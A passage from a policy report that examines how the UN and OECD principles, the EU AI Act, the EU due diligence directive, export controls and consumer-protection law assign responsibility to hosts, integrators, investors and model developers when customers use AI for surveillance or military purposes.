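The OECD's guidance uses the example of an invented company that sells software for monitoring workers through cameras, emails and internal messages. One buyer, which has reportedly been fined for illegal union busting, uses the software to find and dismiss union organisers. The OECD considers that the seller contributed to the harm, because the intended use was likely to hurt people, the design lacked safeguards, and the buyer had a bad record. In a second example, a university gets the software for a study of productivity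 but uses it to secretly monitor its own staff. The OECD considers that the seller did not contribute to this harm, because it had no reason to expect the misuse.

### Where a host, an integrator, an investor and an open-weight developer fit

Neither the UN nor the OECD has published a list that assigns each kind of AI company to a relation. The placements below follow from their definitions, but reasonable people could dispute most of these placements.

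| Company | Likely relation to the harm | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A host that rents storage and AI to an intelligence unit | Directly linked | It contributes if it adapts the service for surveillance, or continues after credible reports of abuse |
| An integrator that builds a phone-tracking product for an agency known for abuses | Contributing | It may only be linked if the agency secretly repurposed a harmless product |
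| A fund with a small stake in the integrator | Directly linked | It contributes if it pays for the tracking product in particular, or urges the company to build it |
| A developer whose open-weight model runs inside the product | Directly linked, or not involved at all | It contributes if it ignored a severe misuse that it could foresee before release |

Companies have a reason to argue that they are only linked to a harm, because the principles expect companies that contribute to harm to help repair it. Banks made this argument first. In 2017 the Thun Group, an association of large banks, argued that a bank generally doesn't contribute to harm a client does with borrowed money. John Ruggie, who had drafted the UN principles, disagreed. He described contribution and linkage as a continuum, on which a company's place depended on how far it had enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew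 or should have known about it, and how well it had tried to reduce it.

A cloud host could defend itself as the banks did, since it rents storage to thousands of customers and doesn't choose what they use it for. Ruggie's answer makes this defence much weaker when the customer is a spy agency. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* suggests that cloud companies may have hoped to avoid scrutiny "by not really knowing how their services were used". Under Ruggie's test, not knowing would not help a host that should have known how its services were used.

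Microsoft's position in the Unit 8200 case depends mostly on this point. Its promise not to read customers' files explains why it never listened to the stored calls, but it could still have asked an intelligence unit why it needed so much storage. Microsoft's strongest defence is that it cut off services within two months of a credible report. The OECD warns that a company linked to a harm may begin contributing to it if the company continues the relationship and does nothing.

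Minority investors have also disputed whether these standards apply to them. In 2012 campaigners complained that the fund manager of Norway's central bank had done too little about a steelworks that the South Korean company POSCO planned to build in India, which threatened to displace thousands of people. The manager owned less than 1 percent of POSCO and argued that the OECD's guidelines didn't apply to shareholdings that small. The Norwegian body that handles such complaints ruled in 2013 that they did. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2022) told the UN that investors can be directly linked to harm through their holdings in technology companies.

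That makes a small stake easy to classify, but it doesn't give the investor leverage. The OECD notes that early investors often have more leverage, because they help shape what a young company does.

These standards are hardest to apply to developers of open-weight models. The UN's definition of a company's business relationships includes "entities in its value chain" and anyone else directly linked to its products. This could cover someone who downloads a model anonymously, even though that person isn't a business partner in the ordinary sense. It seems reasonable to hold the developer responsible for harms it could foresee at release, and for little else. The OECD suggests that a seller can keep some leverage after a resale by withholding updates, support or servers, but someone who runs the model on their own computer may need none of these.

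### What the voluntary standards can enforce

The UN principles have broader coverage than any usage policy because they apply to every company in the chain, "fully and equally" whether it does business alone or through a corporate group. Google therefore couldn't satisfy them by telling DeepMind's staff that a different part of the company had made the sale. Under the principles, a company should also tell its business partners what it requires of them on human rights, so a developer that writes rules only for its direct customers only partly meets this standard.

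The remedies are much weaker. Each government that has signed up to the OECD's guidelines must run a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints against companies. A person whose phone an agency tracked could complain about the host, the integrator and the investor without having a contract with any of them. The office can offer mediation and publish its opinion, but it can't fine anyone or order a company to stop. When the Norwegian fund manager refused to cooperate with the office, the main consequence was public criticism.

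The standards also rely on companies to look for harm and report what they find. They give outsiders no right to inspect a host's contracts or an army's prompts. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by the campaign network OECD Watch, calls the AI guidance useful but says it fails to identify many of the risks. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, objects that the guidance doesn't trace who is accountable when companies support wars in places such as Gaza. The OECD's method could be applied to such cases, but the guidance has few examples that would force a reluctant company to consider military use.

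Criminal law is binding and can also apply to anyone in the chain. According to the UN's commentary, most international rulings define aiding and abetting a crime as knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on it. An engineer who adapts a targeting system for a unit he knows is killing civilians could meet that standard. A developer that doesn't know what a classified network is doing almost certainly wouldn't, so its lack of visibility protects it from liability.

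### Who becomes responsible under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to companies that sell AI in the EU, including foreign ones. It distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, from an AI system, which is a product people can use. The "provider" develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. The "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system.

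Suppose an integrator buys a general office chatbot, adapts it to judge the reliability of evidence, and sells it to the police. The EU AI Act classes that use as high-risk. Under *Article 25* of the Act, the integrator becomes the provider because it changed the chatbot's intended purpose. It must then manage risks, keep technical records and make sure people can oversee the system. A company that puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, also becomes its provider. The Act puts most of the duties on the company that chose the high-risk use, whatever the original developer's policy said.

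The chatbot's original provider loses that role but must help the new provider. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, this help includes technical documentation, warnings about known failures, and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A usage policy that bans police work could probably meet that condition. The ban would excuse the original provider from helping, but it wouldn't make the new provider's product illegal. The new provider would have to meet the Act's requirements with less information, which would deter careful companies at most.

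A company that supplies only a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. The Act exempts most free and open-source components from this duty, but not general-purpose models.

Most of these rules don't apply yet. The July amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The December 2027 date for stand-alone systems also covers law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, the integrator in the example can sell its evidence tool without meeting the high-risk requirements.

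The Act's prohibitions already apply. Since February 2025, for instance, it has banned companies from selling or using AI in the EU to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet. Developers and customers cannot agree to an exemption, and the ban also covers open-source software.

### What developers must tell the companies that build on their models

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give integrators enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet their own obligations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53* shows. Under Annex XII of the Act, this documentation must include the acceptable use policies that apply to the model. The Act doesn't require integrators to obey those policies or pass them on, so an integrator that ignored them would breach the Act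 only if it also broke one of the Act's own rules.

Some open-weight developers don't have to provide this documentation. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the exemption covers models under free and open-source licences that let people access, use and modify them. It doesn't cover the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence also doesn't qualify if it requires very large companies to ask for separate permission, as Llama's does. The licence for OpenAI's gpt-oss has no such condition. A developer can therefore reduce its duties by giving up most of its control over how its model is used.

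Someone who fine-tunes a model rarely takes over the developer's duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the Commission's July 2025 guidance on when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A contractor that fine-tunes an open model on military documents would normally use a tiny fraction of that.

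The Commission can demand documents from a model's provider and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Both powers are much stronger than anything in the OECD's guidelines. But they concern whether the provider documented its model properly, so they would rarely help someone an agency had used the model to track.

### The exclusion of military and national security uses

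The AI Act does not apply to systems that companies sell or governments use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the full provision, which applies regardless of the type of organisation. A private contractor that runs a targeting system for an army is therefore outside the Act, as is the army. The July amendments left this exclusion in place.

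artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives the official reasons. The EU's treaties leave national security to its members, and public international law governs how they fight. These are decent reasons for not letting a product safety regulator judge an airstrike. They do mean that the EU's main law on AI offers nothing in most of the cases that have caused arguments about developers' usage policies. The Act wouldn't have covered Unit 8200's use of AI on stored phone calls, for example, even though some of the data was in the Netherlands.

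The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A contractor that sells the same analysis software to an army and a police force must follow the Act for the sale to the police. But governments can blur this line by calling police work national security. According to Verfassungsblog, a site where legal scholars discuss constitutional law, national security is likely to be hard to distinguish from public security, and the EU's courts may narrow the exclusion because it conflicts with their earlier rulings. Until they do, a ministry that wants to monitor protesters has a reason to give the job to its intelligence service.

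The exclusion also refers only to AI systems, so a developer that sells a general-purpose model to the public in the EU seems to keep its duties for that model even if an army uses it too. An army's contractor could then insist on documentation of the model's weaknesses, though nobody would have to tell the developer about the army's plans.

### The EU directive on corporate due diligence

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive turns parts of the voluntary standards into law. Adopted in 2024, it requires large companies to look for human rights and environmental harm in their own operations, in their subsidiaries and among certain business partners, and to act on what they find. The EU cut it back heavily in early 2026, and it now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and non-EU companies with that much turnover inside the EU.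 They must comply from July 2029.

The directive would bind the biggest hosts, but it does little to cover their customers. It applies to a company's "chain of activities", which includes suppliers and, on the sales side, only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company. This leaves out customers that use the product. The definition also leaves out sales partners for services, and most access to AI models is a service. A contractor large enough to fall under the directive may have to check how a model's developer treats the workers who label its data, but the army that uses the finished software doesn't count as a partner the contractor has to check.

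Under another exception, a company need not examine how its partners distribute, transport or store a weapon or other controlled product once a government has authorised its export. Lawmakers presumably thought the export licence had already dealt with the risk, but the officials who grant licences may care more about preserving an alliance than about protecting people from surveillance.

A lawyer could argue that the directive still applies to a host, because a host stores and processes data on its own servers. Helping with surveillance would then be part of the host's own operations, which the directive covers fully. No court has tested that argument, since the duties haven't started. National regulators will be able to fine companies up to 3 percent of turnover, but the 2026 changes removed the EU-wide rule on when victims can sue, so victims' chances will depend on each country's law.

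### Export controls follow the product

Export controls come closest to a use restriction that still applies after a resale. Under American regulations, a controlled chip remains controlled after it leaves the country. If a distributor in Singapore buys one lawfully and wants to resell it to a company in China, the distributor may need a licence from the US Commerce Department. The rules bind the distributor and its customer even if neither has signed anything, whereas a flow-down clause has to be copied into every contract.

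Whether an exporter needs a licence can also depend on how the buyer will use the product. An otherwise uncontrolled product may need one if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it for nuclear weapons or, in some countries, for military purposes. "Knowledge" includes being aware that such use is highly probable, and officials can infer this awareness if the exporter deliberately avoided learning the facts.

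American rules on arms exports are stricter. A foreign government that buys a controlled weapon must get permission from the State Department before it transfers the weapon or uses it for a purpose the licence didn't cover. If an integrator adapts an AI model specifically for a missile, the adapted version may fall under these rules even if the original model didn't.

The Commerce Department keeps a list of foreign organisations that can't receive certain products without a licence, but a listed company could often buy them through a subsidiary that wasn't on the list. In September 2025, the month Anthropic closed its service to Chinese-owned subsidiaries, the department extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations. It suspended the change that November as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension is due to end on 9 November 2026.

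These controls are less effective when a customer uses a model through the cloud. The department has long held that a customer who uses software on somebody else's server doesn't receive an export of that software. A foreign ministry that sends questions to a model in Virginia gets answers but not the weights. Other rules may still stop the sale, such as sanctions on the customer or a ban on Americans supporting certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence agencies. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the department control remote access.

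Export law restricts published weights even less. In January 2025 the department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the rule exempted open ones. In May, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the whole rule. The export regulations generally don't cover software that anyone may download, so Meta didn't need a licence to publish Llama 2, even though Chinese military researchers could then get it. A control on published weights would be hard to enforce, and it would also block the hospitals and universities that use them.

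European export controls take human rights into account more directly. Since 2021, EU governments have been able to require a licence for surveillance technology that isn't on any control list if the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that learns through its own checks that a buyer plans such use must notify the authorities. However, the rule covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance, so it might apply to a phone-tracking tool but would not apply to the general-purpose model inside it.

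Violating export controls can lead to prison and large fines. How easily officials can detect a violation depends on the product. They can count chips in a warehouse, but an employee can carry a model's weights abroad on a drive. A more basic limitation is that export controls restrict foreigners' access to technology, so they don't apply when an American agency analyses Americans' location records at home.

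Export controls show that governments can write rules that bind everyone who handles a product, and they could write similar rules for surveillance data. Privacy International wants governments to regulate how data brokers collect and resell personal information. If Congress banned agencies from buying location records without a warrant, the ban would apply whichever company's model they used, and a contract that permits any lawful use would no longer allow them to analyse records bought that way.

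### When a public policy becomes enforceable

A company that publishes a promise may have to keep it even if the promise isn't in a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is important enough to affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

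Regulators can act against a company for misleading promises about other companies' conduct. In 2012, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had misled users about several things, including how much of their information outside apps could see. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had violated the resulting order, partly through what it told users about sharing data with app developers.

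Suppose an AI company advertises that "our models are never used for mass surveillance" while knowing that a host sells them for that purpose. Someone who chose its chatbot because of the advertisement could fairly claim that the company had misled them. A usage policy that tells customers "you may not use our service for mass surveillance" is a much weaker basis for a case, because it can be accurate even if a partner sells the same model under other terms. The case would be stronger if the company also claimed to enforce the policy everywhere.

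The FTC can also subpoena documents and testimony, so it could compare a company's public claims about its safeguards with internal records that outsiders can't see, including contracts with partners.

The FTC seems unlikely to sue a developer for letting the Pentagon do more than the developer had promised the public, since the president appoints the agency's leaders. State law may offer a better route. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a California activist sued Nike over press releases and letters defending working conditions at its suppliers' factories. California's highest court ruled that these could count as commercial speech, so the state's laws against false advertising could apply to them. Nike settled the following year, and no court decided whether its statements had been false. Many AI companies are based in California, and they also answer criticism of their partners in statements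 to the press. However, California has since tightened its law, and private plaintiffs must now show that they lost money or property because of the false advertising.

Investors who buy shares sold with a registration statement can also sue the company if that document contains a false or misleading statement about something important. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Anthropic's Form S-1 is a registration statement. If a developer wrote in such a document that all its cloud customers must follow its usage policy, but a large share of them had no such duty, shareholders who lost money when this came out might have a claim. General statements of values are safer for the company. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a case in which Hewlett-Packard's shareholders relied on its code of ethics after its chief executive had broken it. The court called such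 codes "inherently aspirational".

Even a successful case would protect only the customer or shareholder whom the company misled. The person under surveillance usually bought nothing, so they would have no claim. A company can also avoid most of the risk by narrowing its statement, or by deleting it as Google did with its pledge. The partner could still keep selling the model.
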